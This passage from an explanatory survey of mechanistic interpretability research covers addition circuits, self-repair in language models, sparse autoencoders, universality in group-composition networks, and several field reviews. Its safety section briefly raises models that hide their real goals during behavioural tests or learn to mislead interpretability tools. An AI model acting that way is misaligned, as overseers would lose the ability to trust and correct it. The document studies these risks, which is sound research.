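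Their best evidence is a failure that the analysis predicted. In 445 + 555, the carry from the units has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9 before it reaches the thousands. But the network's method for the thousands digit uses no digits to the right of the tens, where 4 + 5 produces no carry. The paper's pseudocode, followed exactly, would give 0 instead of 1,000. The trained network did have a high loss on sums of this kind, even though the researchers had added extra examples to its training data. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) gives another example that the network got wrong, 77778 + 22222.

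These failures would be easy to miss on a test set. In a random sum, a carry from the units digit reaches the thousands digit with a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about once in 220 questions. Räuker and colleagues had argued that engineers should look inside networks to find this sort of flaw, although here the network was tiny and the flaw harmless.

The explanation still has gaps. Quirke and Barez did not confirm by experiment that the MLP works like a table with 60 entries. The network also seems to have a better method for the first two digits of the answer, which they did not work out. They showed which head adds the two digits of a column, but not how. Adding two digits and dropping the tens is itself modular addition, so the network might use Fourier transforms for that step. Nanda's main question is largely answered for this network, but his question about Fourier transforms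 is still open.

The paper doesn't credit the list, but it cites an earlier post by Nanda and Tom Lieberum that described the separate improvements without explaining them. The spreadsheet links to Quirke's explanation twice, once beside five-digit addition and once beside a question about how larger language models add. The explanation may not answer the second question, because a small network trained only on addition may work quite differently from a language model that learned arithmetic from text. Callum McDougall (2023) also used similar puzzles as teaching material in *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, challenging learners to decipher an addition model in September and a list-sorting model in October.

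### Heads that take over from other heads

In the *200 COP in MI* post on techniques and automation, Nanda returns to the backup heads of GPT-2 Small, his example of how ablation can mislead. He asks whether other kinds of heads also have backups, and whether dropout is the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

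In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the same behaviour in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each attention layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score, or logit, of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

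For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since later layers lose information that they might have used. In one example, the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the Greek monster that grew new heads, though they note that the repair is partial.

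They also used simple algebra to show why an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. Suppose one component contributes *x* and a later component contributes *f*, so the output is *x* + *f*. If *f* is always −*x*, the later component cancels the earlier one, and removing the earlier one changes nothing. But *f* might instead be zero when *x* is present and equal the usual value of *x* when it is missing. Removing the earlier component then changes nothing because the later one replaces it. The ablation gives the same result in both cases, although the earlier component's contribution reaches the output only in the second.

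The experiment shows that a network trained without dropout can repair itself, but it doesn't rule out that dropout makes the effect stronger. Nanda's list had included much the same test on GPT-Neo, another model trained without dropout, but the spreadsheet cells beside both dropout questions stayed empty. McGrath and colleagues credit Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested dropout as the cause. They thank Nanda for discussions but do not mention his list.

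Nanda then worked on the problem himself. McGrath and colleagues had removed whole layers and tested only prompts about facts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed one head at a time and used ordinary training text, including a million tokens (words or parts of words) for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

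Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it followed no simple rule. The amount for a single head varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair came from layer normalisation rather than from another head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its final scores, layer normalisation divides the activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new score is 9.5 × 1.02, or 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30% of the repair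 they measured.

Nanda had asked for further kinds of backup head, which suggests a part with the definite job of taking over when another fails. The later papers describe a looser tendency in which heads, neurons and even a rescaling step make up for some of the damage. They do not settle whether induction heads have backups, which was his original example. Work on the subject continues in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), which cites both papers.

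### Neurons in a one-layer language model

The first eight problems in the list are about single neurons in small language models. Nanda was keen on them because, at the time, he knew of no published example of a fully understood neuron in a transformer. He thought one-layer models were a good place to look for one, because a neuron's output goes straight into the scores for the next token, and a researcher can read from the weights which tokens the neuron makes more likely. In larger models, later layers may use the output in complicated ways. He suggested looking for neurons that complete short phrases, such as "ice cream sundae", or for one that responds to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

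In October 2023 Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which also studied a one-layer language model, with 512 neurons in its MLP. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion examples of the MLP's activations rather than try to explain the neurons one by one. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight for every neuron.

One latent responded to Arabic script, and others to DNA sequences and base64. The neuron whose activity most closely matched the Arabic latent's responded to a mixture of languages other than English, so anyone studying neurons would probably have missed the Arabic latent. A human annotator who scored samples of both found the latents much easier to explain than the neurons. However, a larger dictionary had three latents for base64 where a small one had one, an early sign of trouble that later experiments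 examined.

By switching from neurons to latents, the researchers had replaced the problem without solving it. If superposition is common, a complete account of one neuron may be a list of unrelated functions, from which a researcher would learn little about the model. Studying latents avoids this difficulty, but Nanda had also wanted someone to work out from the weights how a neuron computes its output. The examples that activate a latent most strongly indicate what it responds to, and its direction indicates which tokens it makes more likely, but researchers still have to work out how the model computes the underlying feature from its input.

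*Towards Monosemanticity* built on Anthropic's earlier work on toy models, not on Nanda's list. Elhage and colleagues had already proposed searching a trained network for more directions than it has neurons. The cells beside all eight neuron problems in the spreadsheet stayed empty.

### The list goes out of date

In a note added to his list in July 2024, Nanda called it out of date. The list did not cover sparse autoencoders, which he by then considered one of the more interesting areas of research. He hoped the list was still useful as history, and he hoped to write a second version one day.

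This use of sparse autoencoders was just becoming public when he wrote the list. In December 2022, the month his series began, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate features in superposition. The report's main results came from artificial data, and it would have been hard to guess that the method would dominate the field within two years.

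In November 2022, just before Nanda's list, Conjecture published *Current Themes in Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a summary of discussions among researchers from Conjecture, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and elsewhere. It has no graded tasks. It groups its themes under research topics, research practices and tools, building the field, and ways the research might make AI safer. Superposition was prominent among the research topics.

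In July 2024 the interpretability team at Apollo Research published a list of more than 45 project ideas. The team had collected them while deciding what to do next and could not pursue them all. In the introduction, the team praises Nanda's list for helping people into the field but says that many of its problems no longer reflect what researchers consider the frontier.

| Kind of problem | Nanda's list, from December 2022 | Apollo's list, July 2024 |
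|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionary learning | Absent | A major group, with a subgroup on transcoders |
| Networks trained on simple algorithms | A category with 33 entries | No group of its own |
| Image models | A category with 18 entries | No group of its own |
| Reinforcement learning | A category with 22 entries | No group of its own |
| Training networks to be easier to interpret | No category | A group of its own |
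| Theory and philosophy of interpretability | No category | Two groups |

Superposition remained important, but the questions about it changed. Nanda's list has 45 entries on superposition and polysemantic neurons, including the question of how far the predictions of *Toy Models of Superposition* hold in real models. The Apollo projects on sparse dictionaries mostly start from the assumption that real models have features worth extracting, and aim to extract them better or find uses for them. Researchers had not settled the earlier question, but sparse dictionaries gave interesting results if the predictions held, and many researchers moved on to improving the dictionaries.

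The differences between the lists also reflect who wrote them and for whom. Nanda was looking for good first projects, while the Apollo team was planning its own research, so one would expect less practice material and more theory from Apollo. Sharkey helped write both the Conjecture summary and the Apollo list, so the growing attention to sparse dictionaries partly reflects the interests of one researcher and his colleagues. A kind of problem without a heading in a later list may also have moved elsewhere, as the addition puzzles did when they became teaching material.

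### Easy problems as tests of concepts

Nanda had a scientific reason for starting with easy cases, besides wanting to help beginners. In his post on techniques and automation, he estimated that researchers understood only about three circuits in real language models well. He thought it plausible that the field should wait for at least 20 varied examples before putting much effort into automation. Researchers could then test new methods on circuits they already understood. He warned that they could easily fool themselves without such examples. He recommended the survey by Räuker and colleagues and suggested trying its methods on known circuits. In another problem, he asked readers to look in his small models for the "interpretability illusion" that Bolukbasi and colleagues had described in BERT.

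However, 20 circuits chosen because they were easy to find would not be a fair sample of what networks do. Räuker and colleagues had complained that papers report the cases that worked, and choosing a list's problems for tractability creates a similar bias before the research begins. Even if newcomers had solved every algorithmic problem on the list, the results would not show that large language models consist mostly of tidy circuits, because people choose tasks like addition and sorting expecting a tidy answer.

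Failures on easy problems are more informative. A one-layer model is about the most favorable language model for the idea that neurons are a network's natural units, yet the Anthropic team made more progress by analyzing units other than neurons. The backup heads also undermined the idea that a component has a single degree of importance, measurable by removing it. In a 7-billion-parameter model answering simple factual questions, two reasonable measures of importance disagreed in most layers, and there is no reason to expect more agreement in a larger model or on a harder task.

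## The 2024 review for AI safety and its definitions

By 2024 newcomers could practise on Nanda's problems, but Bereska and Gavves observe that the most accessible introductions to the field were still scattered "in a blog or list format". They set out to write a single structured account, hoping to reduce research debt, Chris Olah and Shan Carter's term for the extra work every new reader must do when a field explains its results badly.

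The core of their review is a chapter that puts four definitions and six hypotheses into numbered boxes:

| Box | What it states | What it is about | What the surrounding text adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition: feature | A fundamental unit of a network's representations, with no simpler independent factors inside it | Network internals | The notion is "central yet elusive" |
| Alternative definition: feature | Something a network would ideally give its own neuron if it had enough neurons | Network internals, by way of an imagined larger network | The idea depends on superposition |
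| Definition: circuit | A part of the network made of features and the weights between them | Network internals | Complete analyses remain hard outside small models |
| Definition: motif | A repeated pattern of features or circuits that emerges across models and tasks | Internals of several networks | Curve detectors and induction circuits are examples |
| Superposition | Networks represent more features than they have neurons, in overlapping combinations | Network internals | Polysemantic neurons can have other causes |
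| Linear representation | Features are directions in activation space | Network internals | A useful simplification with known exceptions |
| Weak universality | Networks converge on analogous solutions whose details vary | Internals of several networks | The evidence favours it |
| Strong universality | The same core features and circuits arise in all networks with similar training | Internals of several networks | The evidence is mixed at best |
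| Simulation | A text predictor, if optimised strongly enough, simulates the processes that produced the text | What a language model simulates | Some models keep an internal record of a game board |
| Prediction orthogonality | A predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill | What a language model simulates | No experiment |

Simulation and prediction orthogonality come from a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer janus about what language models do when they continue a text. Keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move in the record of a chess game, and having some representation of the speaker helps it predict the next line of a speech. Under prediction orthogonality, that speaker may have any goals, so a model trained only to predict could write as an agent whose goals its developers would reject.

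Neither hypothesis mentions neurons, directions or weights, so experiments on network internals bear on them only indirectly. Bereska and Gavves cite findings that networks trained on chess, Othello and mazes represent the state of the board or the layout of the maze. The simulation hypothesis would predict this, but so would the much weaker idea that predicting legal moves requires knowing where the pieces are. The simulation hypothesis is also hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any failure by saying that the training wasn't strong enough. Prediction orthogonality is even harder to refute, because it concerns only what a model *can* simulate.

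### Two definitions of a feature

Bereska and Gavves define features as the smallest units of representation. They also discuss an alternative definition, which Elhage and colleagues preferred in 2022, that relies on a hypothetical larger network. The two definitions can disagree even for a network with only four possible inputs.

Suppose the network sees red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares equally often. It must answer 1 for red circles and blue squares, and 0 for red squares and blue circles. Let *r* be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let *s* be 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. Colour and shape are independent, so knowing one doesn't help you predict the other.

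No weighted sum of *r* and *s*, with or without a constant, gives the right answers. Any such sum has the same total for a red square and a blue circle as for a red circle and a blue square, but the correct totals are 0 and 2. The network therefore needs hidden neurons, and two are enough. ReLU(*r* − *s*) responds only to red circles, ReLU(*s* − *r*) responds only to blue squares, and their sum is the answer.

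A network with neurons to spare could usefully dedicate one to red circles, so "red circle" is a feature by the larger-network definition. By the definition that Bereska and Gavves adopt, only colour and shape seem to qualify, because they are the simpler, independent properties that a red circle combines. With ten colours, ten shapes and a task that treats every combination differently, there might be 100 features by the first definition and only 20 by the second.

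The review's glossary complicates this by giving a stricter test, adapted from Engels and colleagues. A feature fails the test if some transformation splits its values into two independent parts, or shows them to be a mixture that includes a lower-dimensional pattern. The red-circle neuron produces a single number, which isn't enough to recover both colour and shape, because a 0 could come from any of the other three inputs. There is nothing to split, so the neuron passes the formal test even though it fails the one-sentence definition that the test is supposed to make precise.

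The angle of a curve raises a different difficulty, which is how many features it counts as. Its cosine and sine describe it completely, but if all angles are equally common, no choice of axes makes the two numbers independent. By the formal test, the angle is therefore one feature with two dimensions, much like the circular features that Engels and colleagues found in language models. However, InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors tuned to different angles, and a larger network could have more of them. The larger-network definition removes the limit on neurons but doesn't specify how many detectors the network would have, so it doesn't determine the number of features.

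Defining a feature as whatever a larger network would represent with its own neuron also changes what the superposition hypothesis claims. Under this definition, almost every network has more features than neurons, provided that a larger network would use the extra neurons. Researchers would still need to test whether the smaller network stores the extra features in overlapping directions or leaves them out, as the toy model of Elhage and colleagues did when its features were always active.

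### Do networks learn the same circuits?

Bereska and Gavves base their verdict on universality mainly on *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks to combine the elements of a group, a structure mathematicians understand unusually well. A group is, roughly, a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing some single one. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called S₅. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in succession.

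Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm that extends the Fourier method for modular addition to every finite group. It replaces each group element with a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Mathematicians call this a representation, which is different from a neural network's representations. Each finite group has a limited number of irreducible representations, from which all the others can be built. The algorithm multiplies the matrices for the two inputs, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each possible answer. Each answer's score is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, and the correct answer scores highest.

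On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour can stand for a rotation of 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8, the algorithm combines rotations of 210 and 240 degrees to get 450, which is 90 after subtracting a full turn. It scores each candidate answer as twice the cosine of the difference between this angle and the candidate's own. The score is 2 for 3 o'clock, where the difference is zero, about 1.73 for 4 o'clock, and −2 for 9 o'clock.

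In one network trained on S₅, two irreducible representations, with one and four dimensions, accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. When the researchers deleted the matrix product for the four-dimensional representation from the hidden layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. They then trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random starting points for each, and trained networks on S₅ from 50 starting points.

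All the networks seemed to use the same algorithm, but even those with identical architecture and training data learned different representations, in different numbers and sometimes in a different order. The researchers had expected networks to learn representations with fewer dimensions, but found only a loose tendency to do so. They concluded that weak universality held but strong universality did not, though they still hoped there might be a "periodic table" of features from which each network learns a few.

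Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for shuffles of five and six cards but reached a different conclusion about the algorithm. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the one-dimensional case, where a matrix is a single number. They argued that neurons sort shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the fifth card to first place.

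Suppose that a neuron helps determine whether two successive shuffles move the fifth card to first place. This happens if the second shuffle takes its top card from the position where the first shuffle put the fifth card. The neuron adds a number for the position where the first shuffle puts the card to a number for the position from which the second takes its top card. In the example, the numbers for one shuffle are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and those for the other have the opposite signs, so the total is zero exactly when the positions match. ReLU turns negative totals into zero, but another neuron with the signs reversed can detect them. There are 25 such questions, one for each card and position, and together the answers identify the combined shuffle.

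Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that did not follow the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which doesn't set negative totals to zero. This should help a network that works by cosets, and the loss did fall. The matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect that improvement.

Two careful teams disagreed about such small networks partly because both algorithms can give the same scores. For the four-dimensional representation that the S₅ networks learned most often, the trace is one less than the number of cards that a candidate and the correct answer put in the same place. The correct answer scores 4, and a shuffle that agrees with it on two cards scores 1. A network that counts matches will therefore look, from its outputs, as if it multiplies matrices.

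Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had identified a real property of individual neurons but hadn't explained how the neurons work together. Every neuron uses one irreducible representation and also follows cosets. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange, and a complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors. This explains why S₅ networks in the 2023 study learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The more common one needs 5 vectors and 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

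Wu and colleagues also turned the explanations into programs that use a network's weights to prove a minimum accuracy without trying every input. Across 100 networks, the proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average, with almost 100% for about half the networks and zero for about half. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network, though they admit that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They then repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be using the coset method and got qualitatively similar results, so passing those tests was weaker evidence for cosets than it had seemed.

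Strong universality still fails for these networks, because the details vary from run to run. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified network that squares numbers where the earlier ones used ReLU. They proved that each neuron learns a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one). For groups in which order makes no difference, such as clock addition, which representation a neuron learns is uniformly random, and this may be one source of the variation. A very wide network of this kind would probably include every representation, so two very wide networks could look much more alike than two narrow ones. The order in which networks learn representations may be less arbitrary, since in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) it depends on how the researchers encode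 the inputs.

The dispute is a bigger problem for weak universality, which holds that networks share underlying principles. Researchers had complete data, tiny networks and a mature mathematical theory, and they still misidentified the shared principle or found only part of it. About half of the networks in the later study did not fit the improved explanation, and some of those seemed to have learned a worse solution. Bereska and Gavves don't specify how similar two solutions must be to count as analogous, so it is unclear what would refute the weak version. They don't discuss the coset paper's disagreement with the study behind their verdict, and cite the paper only in a list of work on grokking, a network's delayed shift from memorising examples to solving the task in general.

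### Methods, safety and a four-part agenda

Räuker and colleagues had sorted methods mainly by the part of the network they explain. Bereska and Gavves sort them by four other properties: whether a method only observes the network or intervenes in it, whether it applies during or after training, how much of the network it covers, and how complete an explanation it gives. Some entries describe what a method aims to do more than what it has achieved. For example, Bereska and Gavves classify sparse autoencoders as comprehensive, but they also explain that the quality of these autoencoders is hard to judge because nobody has a list of the true features for comparison.

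The 2024 review's account of activation patching shows why the type of intervention matters. A researcher runs a model on a prompt about the Colosseum and saves the activations, then runs it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, replacing one activation with its saved counterpart. If the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation was enough to change the location.

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, putting an Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run. Suppose either of two components can supply the answer "Rome". Restoring one in the Eiffel Tower run brings "Rome" back, but spoiling one in the Colosseum run does nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both components, restoring one does nothing, but spoiling one removes the answer. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter.

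Bereska and Gavves argue that behavioural tests are not enough for safety, because a model that hid its real goals would behave well in them and researchers would have to look inside it. They also hope that interpretability could give early warning of new abilities, help developers remove private or dangerous information from a model, and replace theoretical worries about misaligned goals with evidence. They add that it may help much less with risks that arise between systems, such as harmful economic structures, because these need not originate inside any one model.

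Most of these benefits are possibilities. One of the risks, that interpretability could speed up the development of more powerful AI, already has some real examples, including new architectures inspired by the study of induction heads. Even so, "Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review" describes the field's historical effect on capabilities as small. It also warns that governments or companies could use precise editing tools for censorship, that a plausible but wrong explanation could make people trust a dangerous system, and that the pressure of training might teach a capable model to mislead the tools used on it.

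The review's agenda has four parts. One is clarifying concepts, which includes adopting established terms, such as distributed and disentangled representations. It also includes looking for counterexamples to the field's assumptions and asking, for instance, whether features are linear because the architecture favours linearity or for some deeper reason.

The review's recommendations on setting standards largely follow those of Räuker and colleagues, but it adds new collections of networks whose circuits are known in advance, on which researchers can test their methods. It recommends scaling techniques by automating the work and attempting harder tasks as well as larger models. It also recommends expanding the field's scope by studying networks throughout training, working down from overall behaviour as well as up from small parts, and paying more attention to image models and reinforcement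 learning.

### The year's other reviews

Three more reviews appeared within a few months, and their definitions differed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is a technical introduction that uses a single mathematical notation for all the methods. It divides them into those that find which inputs or components caused a prediction and those that decode the information in a model's activations. A footnote defines features as human-interpretable properties of the input.

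Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) organised *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* by task, as a roadmap for beginners. It gives workflows for studying features, circuits and universality, from the first question to the evaluation. The authors require features to be human-interpretable. In their example, a model given the word "dog" might extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Their definition doesn't require features to be basic or independent, so "red", "circle" and "red circle" could all be features of the same model.

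Bereska and Gavves reject the requirement that a feature be understandable to people. They point to adversarial examples, in which changes too small for a person to notice make a network give a wrong answer. Some researchers think the network is responding to real patterns that mean nothing to people. Such a pattern could be a feature for Bereska and Gavves but not for Rai and colleagues. This matters in practice because a team that finds all the human-interpretable features of a model may still miss part of what the model uses.

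In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) begin by objecting that the basic causal units in interpretability research are "often not explicitly defined". They borrow a term from the study of causation, where a mediator is something through which a cause produces its effect. In a neural network, the input is the cause, the output is the effect, and researchers can choose what to treat as the mediator.

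| Mediator | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few of them, so researchers can afford slow methods | It reveals little about how the layer stores or uses information |
| Neuron | Researchers can test every one | It often responds to unrelated things |
| Attention head | There are fewer heads than neurons, and they often capture relations between words | Its output has many dimensions and almost always serves several purposes |
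| Direction | It is often easier for people to interpret | There are infinitely many, and finding one usually means training something extra |
| Non-linear structure | It can capture what single directions miss | Researchers have studied it little |

This approach lets researchers make progress without first agreeing on what a feature is. They can study layers to find roughly where a model retrieves a fact, but may need directions to edit one narrow concept. However, two studies of the same behaviour can explain it in different units, with no obvious way to compare them. Mueller and colleagues therefore ask for standard evaluations that work across types of mediator. They also want researchers to look for new mediators, particularly non-linear ones.

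### Caveats outside the boxes

The boxes in the review by Bereska and Gavves make some ideas look more settled than the surrounding text does. The linear representation hypothesis is the clearest case. They present it as a hypothesis, report evidence against its strict form and recommend continuing to re-evaluate it. But the section on circuits begins "Having defined features as directions in activation space", although neither of their definitions of a feature mentions directions.

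The uniform format of the ten boxes also gives similar weight to claims with very different support. Experiments support superposition, at least in toy models, but none support prediction orthogonality. A reader who uses only the boxes as a summary of the field will miss this difference and most of the caveats.

On the other hand, Bereska and Gavves clearly signal doubt about features by giving two definitions, and they label their hypotheses as hypotheses. Fixed wording is also easier to test, since nobody could have built the red-circle example against a vague remark that features are important.

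The review's wording is less useful where it is inconsistent. In its box, weak universality allows features and circuits to vary with the random starting point. In the glossary, it means that networks with the same task, data and architecture will converge on analogous circuits. The results of Chughtai and colleagues fit the box's definition well, but they fit the glossary's only if circuits built from different representations count as analogous. The definition of a circuit has a similar problem because it depends on what a feature is, and the review defines features in two ways. In the example with four coloured shapes, one researcher could draw a circuit with a feature for red circles and another could draw one with separate features for colour and shape, and each could cite one of the two definitions.

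## The 2025 open-problems paper by 29 authors

The next survey of the whole field after Bereska and Gavves's two-author review came out in January 2025. It had 29 authors from 18 organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Tel Aviv University. They wrote less about vocabulary and more about where the field's methods fail.

### How 29 people wrote one paper

Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research managed the project and reconciled the contributors' perspectives where necessary. His colleague Bilal Chughtai did much of the framing and editing and drew all the figures. Every author helped write or edit some sections and commented on drafts. Schmidt Sciences paid for the work and gave feedback at several stages. In the January version, Sharkey and colleagues warn that the text is Apollo's synthesis and doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any one author or employer. The September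 journal version omits this warning.

A paper written this way is weak evidence of consensus on any single claim. The authors report no vote, so a sentence might have the support of all 29 or only of the few who drafted that section. Six of the 29 worked at Apollo, twice as many as at any other organisation, and Apollo made the final decisions on the synthesis. Still, people don't usually sign a paper they think is badly wrong, and their signatures are the strongest evidence of agreement where the paper criticises their own work. Jeff Wu had helped train sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 while at OpenAI, and Nanda had co-written an evaluation of them on GPT-2 Small. Both signed a paper that lists many of the method's failings, so practitioners probably took those failings seriously.

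The signatures are weaker evidence of agreement where the paper recommends remedies, because several groups of authors each favoured their own. Researchers at Apollo, for instance, were working on ways to decompose a network's weights, while Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus had studied how structure forms during training. The paper mostly lists such proposals without ranking them.

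### What changed between January and September

The two versions share an abstract, a framework and nearly all of their objections to current methods. These are the main differences in substance:

| Subject | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reverse engineering of large networks | Needs much better methods | May never succeed, because the parts could be too complex or too numerous to use |
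| The field's ambitious goals | Significant challenges remain | Significant challenges remain, and the goals may be out of reach |
| Alternatives to sparse dictionaries | Better theory, other training targets, networks built to be easier to decompose | The same, plus decomposing a network's parameters or analysing the functions it computes locally |
| Easy cases | Researchers have deliberately chosen simple tasks | Much of the field's work arguably has this bias, in its choice of models as well as tasks |
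| Effect of training data on a dictionary | Latents depend on the data | Latents depend heavily on the data |
| Features spread over several layers | Hard to turn into a causal account | Still hard, with some recent progress |

Most of these are changes of emphasis, but the doubt about complete reverse engineering is new. Sharkey and colleagues compare the situation with computational neuroscience, where similar worries have led some researchers to study how a brain learns instead of the mechanisms that learning produces. They also define "streetlight interpretability", named after the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look. The January text used the term only for tasks that are simple to define and study.

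### Starting from the network or from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into two approaches. In reverse engineering, the researcher splits the network into parts (decomposition), proposes what each part does (description) and tests whether the proposal makes correct predictions (validation). If the predictions fail, the researcher has to revise either the descriptions or the decomposition. Concept-based interpretability starts with a concept the researcher already has, such as "this text is in French", and looks for the parts of the network that represent it.

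Research on how GPT-2 Small finds an indirect object shows how the three steps of reverse engineering fit together. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues decomposed the model into its attention heads and MLP layers, then intervened on them to find which ones affected the answer.

They next described what those parts do, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) summarise in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Some heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others use this information to steer a third group, the name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

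To validate such an account, researchers usually check three properties. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model on the task, minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, and complete if nothing outside it matters. Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to construct prompts on which the model goes wrong. This is a demanding test because a false explanation would be little help in finding the model's failures. For example, if the model works by excluding the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should cause errors.

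Each step can still go wrong. An attention head may do several unrelated jobs, so heads are no more reliable as units than neurons. The backup heads make it hard to judge completeness, since they contribute little until another head is missing. Researchers also tend to report faithfulness as an average, which can hide errors on individual prompts. Suppose the full model scores the right name 3 points above the wrong one on every prompt, while the circuit alone scores it 5 points above on half of the prompts and 1 point above on the rest. Both average 3 points, but the circuit is off by 2 points on every prompt. Joseph Miller, one of the 29 authors, and his colleagues found that published circuits had a similar problem, approximating the model well on average but poorly on individual prompts.

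A concept-based study of the same behaviour might train a probe to detect whether the repeated name comes first or second, then intervene on the direction it finds. This takes less work than explaining a whole circuit, but it can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to label. Image classifiers, for example, rely on texture more than people do, and may identify an elephant by its skin instead of its shape. Because of this limitation, Sharkey and colleagues consider reverse engineering necessary.

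The two approaches overlap more in practice than in the framework. The indirect-object study is a standard example of reverse engineering, yet it began with a task that people defined, which is a human concept. The model might have a general mechanism for avoiding repeated names rather than one devoted to indirect objects, in which case the researchers observed only one use of that general mechanism.

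### Plausible descriptions

Description is the step at which researchers can most easily fool themselves. They can find a plausible theme in the inputs that most strongly activate a part, even if that part is a direction chosen at random. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an automatic test making the same mistake. A feature was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "the word 'stop'" got a high score because the scoring method mainly rewarded explanations for covering the cases in which the feature was active. If a text contained "stop" 100 times and only ten of these followed "don't" or "can't", the explanation would correctly predict all ten activations but also predict 90 that didn't occur.

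Sharkey and colleagues list several stricter tests. Researchers can replace part of a network with a handmade version built from the explanation, as an earlier team did with InceptionV1's curve detectors. They can also try a method on a network they already understand because they compiled it from a short program. For Sharkey and colleagues, the highest standard is to use an explanation on practical tasks that were not chosen to favor it, and do at least as well as methods that ignore the network's internals. They add that few evaluations meet this standard, and that interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in those that do.

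"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also suggests that the field choose a few networks for everyone to study, as biologists study fruit flies and mice. These networks should be open, cheap to run and typical of many others, and researchers should be able to retrain them from different random starting points. GPT-2 and the small modular-addition network meet only some of these conditions. Shared networks would let teams check one another's results, as happened with the networks trained on permutation groups, but a field that studied only convenient networks might develop methods that don't work on others.

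### How much a sparse dictionary loses

Decomposition gets the longest criticism because an error at this step carries over into the other two steps. Most of it concerns sparse dictionary learning. The most measurable objection is that dictionaries don't reproduce a model's activations accurately enough. Researchers test this by replacing the activations at some point in the model with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring how much worse the output gets.

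The figure that Sharkey and colleagues give for GPT-4 matches the original paper by Gao and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. When the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network. A complete account of GPT-4 would need autoencoders at many layers, and their errors would probably accumulate.

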